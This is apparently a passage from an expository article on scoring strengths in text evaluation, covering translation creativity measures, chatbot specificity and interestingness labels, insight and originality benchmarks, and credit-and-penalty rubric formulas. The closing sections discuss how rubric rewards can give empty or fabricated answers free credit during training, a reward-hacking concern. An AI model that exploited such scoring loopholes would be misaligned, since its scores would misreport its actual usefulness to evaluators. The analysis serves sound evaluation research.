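| Dutch | Post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 | 91.3 |
| Dutch | Machine | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 | 79.3 |

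Counting strengths did not change the ranking of the versions in this study, but it did change the gaps between them. The Catalan human and post-edited versions are 1.4 points apart by deduction and 10 points apart in creativity, and about nine of those ten points come from the creative shifts. The reviewers also saw a clear difference, calling the human version extremely good and placing the post-edited one between slightly and moderately good. In interviews, the translators said that the machine's proposals limited them, and one compared post-editing to wearing a corset.

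The kudos hardly affect the creativity score. The Dutch reviewers gave the human translation 31 kudos, which add 1.2 points to its score. On a deduction scale, the same 31 kudos could decide whether the translation passes. Smartling's default pass mark is 98, so the Dutch human translation would fail with 97.1, even though its reviewers rated it extremely good. If each of the kudos took one point off the penalty, it would pass with 98.3.

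Guerberof-Arenas and Toral had used an earlier version of the measure in *The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience* (2021), for a story about a killing in a shopping mall. A single professional judged the Catalan translations, and the human version scored higher for creativity than the post-edited and machine versions. In the same study, 88 Catalan readers each read one version. The human translation came first for narrative engagement and for how readers received the translation, but the post-edited one came marginally ahead for enjoyment despite its lower creativity score.

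Researchers have kept using the units and shifts. In *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?*, Guerberof-Arenas, Valdez and Dorst (2024) applied them to three literary texts that eleven students translated and post-edited at the start and end of a translation technology course. The literary study in which GPT-5.2 marked praised passages as errors is also part of this research.

In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) borrowed the idea of scoring only selected passages but let an audience select them. They used the subtitles of five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in everyday talk, and scored only the 71 most popular lines from an earlier online poll of fans' favourites. Scoring only these lines avoids a weakness of whole-text scores, in which a few decisive lines count for almost nothing among thousands of routine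 ones.

In one of the films, a man dressed as a wolf introduces himself in rhyme. Language models usually translated the line accurately but without the rhyme, losing the joke. When the researchers added a short explanation of why the line mattered, current models mostly rhymed it. Zamaraeva and colleagues still score these passages by their errors, but a reviewer who knows a line is famous for being funny has grounds to mark an unfunny version as a failure.

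### How much a strength should be worth

Every scheme that puts strengths and errors into one sum also sets an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

| Scheme | Credit | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Hurtado Albir, as reported by Waddington | exceptional solution | one serious error |
| Smartling's default | kudos | nothing |
| User's request to Phrase | kudos | two or three 1-point errors |
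| Guerberof-Arenas and Toral | kudos | one minor error |
| Guerberof-Arenas and Toral | creative shift | almost three major errors |

The last rate follows from the two divisions in the creativity formula. One shift adds 100 / 185 = 0.54 to the score and one error point subtracts 100 / 2,548 = 0.039, so a shift offsets 13.8 error points, nearly as many as a critical error carries in the same study. Any acceptable departure from the literal wording therefore earns almost 14 points, compared with one kudos point for a solution that the reviewers found exceptionally good. A translator who knew the formula would paraphrase wherever possible, since each paraphrase would raise the score substantially even if it contained a minor error.

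The rate also depends on how many units the annotators mark. The two who prepared the Vonnegut story agreed on 77 units, and another 108 came from only one of them. The study kept all 185. If it had kept only the 77, a shift would have been worth 33 error points for the same story and translations.

It is better to set the rate by testing it. Freitag and colleagues tried a range of weights for a major error before they settled on 5 points. An evaluator could set the bonus similarly, by asking readers to choose between pairs of texts and finding the bonus size that best predicts their choices. For fiction, there is a first hint in Ferstler and colleagues' highlights. Letting one word of good wording cancel one word of poor wording matched most of the readers' choices. The best rate for a novel will be wrong for a contract, so evaluators need to test each kind of text separately.

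No exchange rate between bonus points and error points deals well with critical errors. Smartling's example is a missing "not" in a set of terms and conditions, a 25-point deduction. In a single sum, thirteen 2-point bonuses would more than offset it, as would two creative shifts at 13.8 points each, but the text would still mislead readers about the contract. The ATA's cap reduces this risk by limiting the total credit. A stricter rule would fail any text with a critical error, regardless of its other points. That would probably be too harsh for a short story, where a critical error may be no more than a spoiled joke.

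An evaluator who has to keep a maximum of 100 can leave room for strengths by giving an error-free text 90. Text A would then get 90. Text B, with its two 2-point bonuses, would get 89.2 and still come second, but with two 5-point bonuses it would get 90.4 and come first. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the bonuses relative to the error deductions, not on the starting score.

### Whether reviewers agree on what is good

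A bonus is fair only if different reviewers would award it to roughly the same passages. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral measured agreement on errors and on creative shifts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Version | Errors, Catalan | Errors, Dutch | Shifts, Catalan | Shifts, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
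| Post-edited | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Machine | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

For the human translations, the reviewers agreed much better on the shifts than on the errors, probably because they all judged the same 185 units for shifts but had to find the errors themselves. The comparison slightly overstates agreement on the shifts because it leaves out units that a reviewer had classed as unacceptable. It also doesn't count disagreement over which units to judge, and the two annotators who chose them agreed on fewer than half.

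Reviewers can agree that a translator departed from the source but disagree about whether the result deserves praise. Vonnegut describes a floor "paved with spattered dropcloths", and the Catalan human translation leaves out the spatters. All three reviewers classified this as an omission, but two called it a shortcut and the third called it creative.

Reviewers also differ in how freely they give kudos. The Dutch reviewers gave the human translation 31 on average and the Catalan reviewers gave theirs 5, although both groups rated the translation extremely good. The Dutch reviewers also marked more than twice as many error points, which suggests that they marked more of everything, although the Dutch translation may also have had more to praise. With large bonuses, such habits would lead to large differences in score.

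Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for these reviewers. GPT-5.2, for example, would often have deducted points where professionals wanted to add them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from short stories. It compared human ratings on 11 subjective qualities with automatic measures and language models' judgments. The automatic measures barely correlated with the human ratings on any of the 11 qualities. The models favoured their own writing, and their scores did not follow the most subjective human ratings.

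### Liked and disliked passages in a model's answers

Annotators can also mark praise on text that isn't a translation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected such marks to train a model. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators read the answers in pairs, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked their reasons on a list and chose the better answer in each pair.

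Annotators could like a passage for reasons such as stating a useful fact, drawing a sensible conclusion or flagging an important caveat. They could dislike one not only for errors but also for feeling generic, lacking depth or copying the source without adding insight. This let them mark blandness directly, which is hard to do with an ordinary error typology. The instructions told them to take time over the question, skim the document and think about what they would like to see in an answer, so they had something to compare the answer with.

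In 277 answers, the annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages and only 145 liked ones, so at least 132 answers had no liked passage. If each disliked passage deducted one point, each liked passage would have to add about nine for the two totals to balance. The readers of literary translations, by contrast, highlighted far more good wording than poor wording in the human versions. How often people praise depends on the text and the instructions, so a bonus that works for one task can't simply be reused for another.

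Annotators reached a kappa of 0.47 on which answer was better, but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything. One annotator might well endorse a mark that another had made. This is a fair defence if the marks serve as suggestions for revision, but a weaker one if they are added up into a score, because the total would depend on how many passages each annotator chose to mark.

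Llama used the marks as suggestions for rewriting each answer from beginning to end, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each fix gave a pair of texts, before and after, and the team trained the model to prefer the later version. For comparison, the team also trained the model in the more common way, on the annotators' choices between two whole answers. People then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a higher number means more wins.

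| What the model learned from | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Choices between two whole answers | 1465 |
| Revision of the first disliked passage only | 1525 |
| Original answer against fully revised answer | 1612 |
| Every step of the revision | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the lead of 169 points over ordinary choices means the model trained on every step should win about 73% of comparisons. The lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 247 points, and the difference between the last two rows is not significant. Highlighting took annotators little extra time, raising the time per pair of answers from 419 to 455 seconds.

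The liked passages played almost no part in this. Llama was given them when it revised an answer, but no step rewrote them and no training pair rewarded the model for producing them. The gains therefore come from repairing what people disliked, which included dullness as well as mistakes. CH-Wang and colleagues ask whether annotators could skip marking the liked passages. To train on these passages, the team could have paired each answer with a copy that lacked the liked passage, but 145 liked passages would have yielded only about a ninth as many pairs as the 1,303 complaints.

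## Scoring specificity, insight and originality on their own scales

An evaluator can also keep the error score as it is and score each strength on its own scale. A client can still use the error score to see how much repair a text needs. Because the scores are not added together, nobody has to decide how many errors an insight is worth.

Each scale needs a criterion that raters can apply. Raters asked only whether a text is insightful will each interpret the word slightly differently, so researchers write operational definitions, which replace the abstract word with something a rater can check in the text.

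### Specificity

Chatbots of the late 2010s often gave replies that would have suited almost any conversation. To measure this, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked crowd workers two yes-or-no questions about each reply from Google's new chatbot, Meena, and from its competitors. The workers judged whether the reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. A reply that made no sense counted as not specific. When someone says "I love tennis", the answer "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. An answer that mentions Roger Federer would count as specific.

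The team also built GenericBot, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They tested it on 1,477 short conversations and compared it with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft.

| Bot | Replies that make sense | Specific replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

GenericBot beats DialoGPT when the two are scored on sense alone. Text C, the 20-word non-answer about the buses, beats Text B under deduction scoring for much the same reason. Adding the second question puts DialoGPT ahead of GenericBot.

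People don't reach 100% either. In the same study, 97% of human replies made sense, but the human average over the two questions was 86%, so only about 75% were specific. A vague reply such as "ok" is sometimes the right one, so a specificity score, unlike an error score, has no natural full mark. A writer who tried to make every sentence specific would probably produce something odd.

Five workers labelled each reply. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for making sense and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues had tried other questions in pilot studies but dropped them because they added no information and the more subjective ones lowered agreement.

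Two years later, Google researchers found that the two questions were no longer enough to distinguish better replies from worse ones. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Meena's successor, gives the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. A bot could answer that you pick the ball up and then throw it, which makes sense and is specific to the question but doesn't help the person asking. A better answer describes how to hold the ball and swing the arm. The researchers therefore added a third yes-or-no label, "interestingness", for replies that are likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or that are unexpected, witty or insightful.

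Workers judged specificity only if a reply made sense, and interestingness only if it was also specific. Each label needed a "yes" from at least three of five workers. This order stops a witty remark unrelated to the conversation from earning credit. Later results in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) suggest why scoring interestingness is useful. Across three models, human scores for sense ranged only from 0.84 to 0.85, while those for interestingness ranged from 0.70 to 0.74.

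LaMDA's developers also measured factual content in two ways. "Groundedness" is the share of replies making factual claims whose claims are supported by a reliable source. "Informativeness" is the share of all replies that make supported claims. Suppose a cautious bot makes factual claims in 10 of 100 replies and 9 of those are supported, while a bolder bot makes them in 60 and 48 are supported. The cautious bot scores higher on groundedness, 90% to 80%, but lower on informativeness, 9% to 48%.

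Meena's question needs adapting for long texts, since a 500-word answer is rarely specific or generic throughout. An evaluator could ask whether each sentence could appear unchanged in a report about another town. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) similarly reversed the question by having users mark replies that would have fitted many different situations. Nearly every sentence of Text A could appear in another town's report, but Text B's sentences about the two routes and the hospital could not. The error type "bland" gave annotators no standard of comparison, whereas this test lets them compare a sentence with other reports where it might have appeared.

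Specificity still has only modest value, because a text can be highly specific without explaining anything. An example would be a list of the registration numbers of all the town's buses.

### Insight

The most active work on scoring insight concerns deep research agents, AI systems that search the web at length and write a report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each report on comprehensiveness, insight (also labelled "depth"), instruction-following and readability. A separate procedure checks whether the cited web pages support the statements that cite them.

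The instructions define insight as the "depth, originality, logic, and value of the analysis and conclusions". That is too broad to apply, so the judge first writes more detailed criteria for the task and gives each a weight. It then reads the report alongside a reference report for that task and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The final score is the report's weighted total divided by the sum of both reports' weighted totals. A report that gets 6 against the reference's 8 would score 6 / 14, or about 43 on a scale of 100, and one with the same total as the reference would score 50.

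Du and colleagues have the judge compare each report with a reference because the judge gave uniformly high scores when it read reports alone. Scores can therefore bunch at the top of a scale for strengths too, although here the cause is a lenient judge, and comparison with a reference spreads them out again.

These are the results for four of the 16 systems they tested:

| System | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Citation accuracy |
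|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.5 | 48.5 | 81.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.9 | 45.3 | 78.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 40.7 | 39.4 | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search | 24.8 | 22.8 | 94.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have ranked first of the 16 systems on citation accuracy alone, but it had the third-lowest score for insight. It averaged only about 10 supported citations per report, compared with 111 for Gemini.

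The insight score may not measure a separate quality, however, because across the 16 systems it has a correlation of 0.99 with the comprehensiveness score. Agents that find more may also analyse better, and averaging over many tasks makes such correlations stronger, but the judge may also be basing both scores on one overall impression of the report. The insight score also doesn't establish that the analysis is true. Du and colleagues remove the citations before the judge reads the report, and the citation check covers only statements that have a citation, so an uncited explanation that is impressive but false could pass both.

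Du and colleagues compared the judge with people by having three experts score each report from four agents on 50 Chinese tasks. The judge agreed with the experts' average about which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. A judge simply asked for one overall score reached only 58.9%. The comparison concerns overall quality, so it doesn't show that the judge recognises insight. If the experts' figure compares individuals, the judge also had an easier target, because an average of three experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's. The team left 13 of the 50 tasks out of its task-by-task correlations because the experts' scores on them were too inconsistent.

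Other evaluators give the judge a narrower definition. The prompt in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reserves high scores for reports that go beyond common knowledge, for example by pointing out less obvious connections or looking at the topic in a new way. It rules out high scores for answers that are "factually correct but generic", which describes Text A. *AnalysisBank* (2026), on financial reports, defines insight for human raters as substantive, non-obvious analysis based on the data, such as a specific causal explanation or a projection. It excludes restated facts and boilerplate. This definition would count the link between the hospital's shift times and the lost riders as an insight, but not the remark that ridership depends on a range of factors.

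Annotators can disagree even when they have a good definition. Two annotators for *AnalysisBank* ranked the three reports in each of 30 sets by insight, and they agreed on the second-place report in only 36.7% of sets, hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Several newer benchmarks break insight into items that a judge can check, rather than asking for an overall impression. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses more than 2,500 criteria written by experts and reports separate results for synthesis and "implicit reasoning". DeepResearch Bench II, the successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, has 9,430 such items for 132 tasks. According to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the items, and reports receive separate pass rates for information recall, analysis and presentation.

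In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction. They build a tree of related facts by following links from a Wikipedia article for up to three steps. Each link becomes an item, and the judge decides whether the report covers it. Breadth measures how many main branches a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows the chains of facts within them. The benchmark has 44,102 items for 144 tasks. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 53.1 for breadth and 61.9 for depth.

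Agreement is much better here. The judge's decisions on single items scored 0.893 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Three experts also rated 72 reports for depth from 1 to 10, and the benchmark's depth scores put the reports on each task in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

But this kind of depth is coverage, and every item comes from Wikipedia, so a report that drew a correct conclusion nobody had published would get no credit for it. The council's list of ten things had the same gap. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives its items from expert reports, records which analyses a report completes and which it lacks. It leaves the validity of the arguments out of its combined score because the rules tested for judging validity still need work.

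*Insights Generator* (2026) compared ratings of insight with a practical result. Two systems wrote reports on why an AI agent was failing, and twelve experts rated all 23 findings from 1 to 5 for correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness for action. One system led slightly on depth (by 0.17) and the other on correctness (by 0.14), but neither difference was significant, and the experts barely agreed with each other. Practitioners then used the reports to repair the agent without knowing which system had written them. Performance rose by 30.4 percentage points with the first system's reports and by 16.2 with the second's. The ratings did not reflect this large difference in value. The council could run a similar test on Text B by moving the timetable and counting the passengers.

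### Originality

Psychologists have tested people for originality since the 1960s. In the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, for example, people suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, and their answers are scored for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted these four criteria to short stories. Eight experts in creative writing proposed 126 ways to measure them, and the team condensed these into 14 yes-or-no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

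Three of the questions are about originality. They ask whether an average reader would take a unique and original idea from the story, whether the writing is free of clichés, and whether the form is original. The rater must justify each answer in writing. A story's total is the number of questions it passes, out of 14.

Ten other experts applied the test to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the rest at similar length from one-sentence summaries of those twelve stories' plots. Three experts judged each story. The table shows how often the stories passed and how well the experts agreed, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

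| Question | New Yorker | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original idea | 75.0% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 0% | 0.66 |
| No clichés | 91.7% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% | 0.40 |
| Original form | 63.9% | 8.3% | 0% | 2.8% | 0.41 |
| All 14 questions | 84.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 0.41 |

These models are long out of date, so their pass rates are a poor guide to how current ones would do. The figures for agreement between experts have dated less. The experts agreed more on whether a story offered an original idea than on whether its parts formed a coherent whole, where kappa was only 0.27. For the total number of questions passed, the correlation between experts was 0.69. Disagreements over single questions partly cancel out in the total.

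The questions also reflect a particular taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their experts came mostly from literary fiction, and that the question about form disadvantages writers who work skilfully within a traditional form. The test can therefore be fairly reliable for the kind of stories those experts admire but unfair to others.

Language models could not apply the test in 2023. The team gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 the same questions with extra explanation, and the models' agreement with the experts' majority verdicts averaged close to zero. GPT-4 did best on clichés, with a kappa of 0.31.

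Newer models do better, at least on very short texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five graduate students rate 200 Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Many of the texts were a single sentence. The raters scored originality from 1 to 3. A text got 1 if it contained a cliché or a highly predictable pair of words, 2 if it gave a familiar phrase a small twist, and 3 if it combined words in a surprising way. They also rated fluency, elaboration, emotion, attractiveness and overall creativity.

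Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rated the same texts. Their average rank correlation with the students' mean rating was about 0.40 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness. For overall creativity, it was 0.34 on the human texts and 0.20 on the machine ones. Having several models vote or debate did not clearly improve the results.

A correlation of 0.40 is better than it looks, because the students' ratings were noisy. The average of their five ratings for originality had a reliability of 0.395, where 1 would mean no noise. Even a perfect judge's scores can't correlate with that average much more strongly than the square root of its reliability, about 0.63. The models' correlation was nearly two thirds of that.

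More worryingly, the judges' scores depended partly on how the question was worded. DeepSeek-V3 was the best judge of originality on the human texts, but when Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the originality question, its new scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with its old ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on fluency, the correlation fell to 0.33. An evaluator who uses such a judge should at least average its scores over several wordings.

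Modarres and colleagues also built a simple formula for originality. It multiplies how unpredictable a text is to a language model by how much its meaning differs from that of other texts on the same topic. Its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings across all texts, and on human-written texts it performed about as well as Claude. Random words would also be unpredictable, so the team devised a separate check that a text is well formed.

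Models may also give higher scores than people do while ranking texts the same way. In *MedInsightBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on medical data, automatic novelty scores were higher than human ones but ranked the methods in the same order. Such a judge can compare two systems, but a pass mark set from human ratings would be too low for its scores.

### Are strengths too subjective to score?

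A common objection is that strengths, unlike errors, are a matter of taste. If so, raters should agree much more on errors than on strengths.

The figures can be compared roughly by asking how many raters an evaluator would need. If r is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is about

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The last column of the table gives the smallest k that brings this to 0.8, a common target. The studies use different measures of agreement, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The figure for the Persian texts comes from applying the formula in reverse to the reliability of the five-rater average.

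| What raters judged | Study | Agreement, r | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a Catalan human translation | Guerberof-Arenas and Toral | 0.14 | 25 |
| Whether a reply makes sense | Adiwardana and colleagues | 0.42 | 6 |
| Whether a reply is specific | Adiwardana and colleagues | 0.30 | 10 |
| Whether a story is coherent | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 0.27 | 11 |
| Whether a story has an original idea | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 0.66 | 3 |
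| Total on the 14 story questions | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 0.69 | 2 |
| Originality of short Persian texts | Modarres and colleagues | 0.12 | about 30 |
| Quality of single findings | *Insights Generator* | 0.10 | 36 |

The objection is right about some strengths and wrong as a general rule. Agreement on specificity is lower than agreement on sense, as it predicts. But the experts agreed far better on original ideas in stories than reviewers did on errors in a good translation. (That translation is the worst case for errors, since the reviewers agreed better on the machine translations.)

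How much raters agree depends on the texts as much as on the criterion. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts compared authors such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux with GPT-3.5, and that difference is easy to see. They would probably agree less about two *New Yorker* stories. The Persian texts were short and much more alike, and a three-point scale left little room to separate them. Raters who mark errors also disagree about the small differences between texts that are nearly equal.

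The form of the question also seems to matter. The high figures come from yes-or-no questions about something fairly concrete, or from totals of many such questions, and the lowest comes from 1-to-5 ratings of qualities such as depth. *AnalysisBank* suggests that ranking alone doesn't solve the problem.

Using more raters can also reduce the effect of disagreement between them. An evaluator who hires ten people to judge specificity gets a usable score, at ten times the price of hiring one. But more raters can't fix a lasting difference in taste. If half the readers love experimental prose and half hate it, the average will be a mild approval that neither group feels.

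### A profile without a ranking

Suppose an evaluator scores the three answers about the buses on separate scales. The marks for the strengths are invented, like the texts.

| Text | Error score | Sentences specific to the town | Insight, 0–10 | Original finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bland | 100 | 0% | 1 | no |
| B: insightful | 98.4 | 80% | 8 | yes |
| C: non-answer | 100 | 0% | 0 | no |

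The profile shows that Text A is correct but empty. The writers can also see from it that Text B needs four corrections and Text A needs some research. *LaMDA* gives this benefit as a reason for keeping the scores separate, since developers could look at the replies that scored badly on one scale and work on that fault.

But the profile doesn't rank Text B above Text A. Without weights, one text ranks above another only if it scores at least as well on every scale and better on at least one. Text B scores worse on the error scale, so neither text ranks above the other, even if the better one seems obvious to a reader. Adding scales leaves more pairs unranked. With four unrelated scales and no ties, one text would beat the other on all four in only 1 pair in 8.

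Scales overlap in practice, but they still often rank systems differently. The 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested form 120 pairs, and in 73 of them the system with the higher insight score had the lower citation accuracy. Even breadth and depth in *DRBench Pro*, which come from the same items, rank 26 of 120 pairs in opposite orders. Averaging the scales can hide such differences. In the Meena study, two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, had the same average score, although Mitsuku's replies made sense more often and Cleverbot's were more often specific.

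A writer can revise a draft without a ranking, but a program needs one to choose among several replies, so LaMDA's developers had to combine their scales when they used them for this. They trained the model to predict the crowd workers' labels for its own candidate replies. After removing unsafe candidates, it ranked the others by three times the probability of making sense, plus the probability of being specific, plus the probability of being interesting. The developers chose these weights because they worked well in practice. A generic reply that is certain to make sense but has no chance of being specific or interesting scores 3, and so does a livelier one with a 60% chance of earning each label. With equal weights, the livelier reply would score higher, at 1.8 to 1.

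## Rubrics that combine credits and penalties

Like LaMDA's ranking formula, a rubric combines several judgements into one number. Some items are presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as the names of the two bus routes that lost riders. Others are absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, such as a false figure.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical answers, combines credits and penalties. It has 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive if it describes something a good answer contains and negative if it describes a fault.

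### What an empty answer earns

Let C be all the credits a rubric offers and D all the penalties it threatens. An answer earns c of the credits and incurs d of the penalties. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out HealthBench's rule, which divides the net points by the available credits:

score = (c − d) / C

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that also gives credit for every penalty avoided, and divides by all the points:

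score = (c + D − d) / (C + D)

Suppose a rubric has 20 possible credits and 10 possible penalty points. An empty answer earns no credits and incurs no penalties, so it scores 0 / 20 = 0 under HealthBench's rule and 10 / 30 = 0.33 under the other rule.

A rubric of this kind for the council's question about the buses might give 6 points for naming the two routes, 6 for the link with the hospital's shift times, 4 for the size of the loss and 4 for a workable remedy. It might also deduct 6 points for a misleading figure and 4 for blaming the wrong cause.

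| Answer | Credits | Penalties | HealthBench's rule | Rule with credit for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text B without its wrong figure | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Text B | 12 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Text A, Text C or an empty page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A wrong figure and nothing else | 0 | 6 | −0.30 | 0.13 |

Both rules rank Text B above the bland answer and the non-answer, which deduction scoring failed to do. They also rank every other pair in the same order, because the second score equals (C × first score + D) / (C + D) and so rises and falls with the first for any one prompt. An empty answer's score depends on the formula, but which answers it outscores depends on the weights. Under either rule, it outscores any answer whose penalties exceed its credits.

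This limits the harm that free credit can do in training. Most of the training studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, therefore makes no difference. If the rubric score were the only reward, both rules would train the model in practically the same way.

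The choice of rule matters more when someone reads the scores as grades. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers to HealthBench questions under both rules. The starting model got 0.212 under HealthBench's rule and 0.474 under theirs, and the final trained model got 0.308 and 0.539. The same improvement is therefore a gain of 45% under HealthBench's rule and 14% under theirs. If penalties make up the same share of every rubric, these scores imply that the share is about a third. An empty answer that incurred no penalties would then score about 0.33 under Mahmoud and colleagues' rule, which is 70% of the starting model's score.

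When scores are averaged over prompts, changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. For example, one rubric might have no penalties and another might have penalties equal to its credits. Under HealthBench's rule, suppose model X scores 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second, while model Y scores 0.7 and 0.5. X then leads on average, 0.65 to 0.60. If responses also earn credit for avoiding penalties, the scores on the second rubric become 0.9 and 0.75, and Y leads, 0.725 to 0.70. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, however, all eleven versions of the model kept their order.

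Cutting off negative scores at zero has a larger effect. In the HealthBench rule as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* describes it, a single answer can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations has to stay between 0 and 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a version that cuts off each answer's score at zero. Two answers scoring −0.30 and 0.30 average 0 under the first version and 0.15 under the second. Under the second, the answer with a wrong figure and nothing else scores the same as the empty page, and adding more false statements would not lower its score. Training on that reward would not favor a blank answer over a made-up one when the model had nothing useful to say.

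### Pitfalls worded as credits

A rubric can give credit for avoiding errors without using the second formula. If its writer replaces "contains a false claim", at −10 points, with "avoids false claims", at +10, the item checks the same thing. But every item now has a positive weight, and an empty answer gets the 10 points. Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics had only positive weights, so they never used the part of their formula that handles negative weights. Some items still rewarded avoiding errors, such as one requiring that the answer "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

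Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, word their penalties in the same positive way. They had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by a reference answer to each question. Every item has one of four labels, each with a fixed weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9), which is a common mistake to avoid. The score is the total weight of the items the answer meets divided by the total weight of all items.

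Pitfalls make up 13.1% of the medical items and 14.5% of the science items. With these weights, an answer that met every pitfall item and no others would earn about 16% of the available weight in medicine and 18% in science.

An empty answer would probably earn somewhat less, because it doesn't avoid every pitfall. One sample question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The pitfall is recommending the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. An empty answer avoids this pitfall, but it would lose points if the rubric penalized every answer that fails to mention those risks. A minus sign therefore doesn't make an item an absence criterion, and an evaluator has to read the items as well as the formula to know what an empty answer earns.

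Gunjal and colleagues tested whether pitfalls help in training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with rubrics written by a language model, and evaluated it on 1,000 other prompts.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All items | 37.2% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Without the category labels | 38.8% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

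Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while removing everything except the essential items lowered performance by 2.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how the model will fail. A language model that guesses at likely mistakes may list ones that the trained model never makes. If all the sampled answers avoid a pitfall, each gets the same 0.9 for it, so the item doesn't affect training.

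In another version, the judge read the whole rubric, with its labels, and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10, without a formula. This did better overall than adding up the weights, probably because a judge can take account of how the items interact. But nobody can work out in advance what score an empty answer will get, or how one serious error will affect the score.

### Making errors cost more than silence

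Some schemes distinguish a wrong statement from a missing one within a single item. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does this for three of its five scoring dimensions. Each item is worth the same share of 100 points. An answer gets the full share for meeting an item, half for meeting it partly, nothing for an omission, and minus half for an error. One answer met one of seven items, met three partly and omitted three, for a score of 35.71. If it had got the three omitted items wrong, it would have scored 14.29.

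These values set the minimum probability of being right at which a statement is worth making. If a statement has a probability p of being right, its expected gain is p − 0.5 × (1 − p) of the item's share, which is positive when p is above one third. A larger penalty for errors would raise that threshold. But the total can't fall below zero, so a very poor answer could contain further errors without scoring lower.

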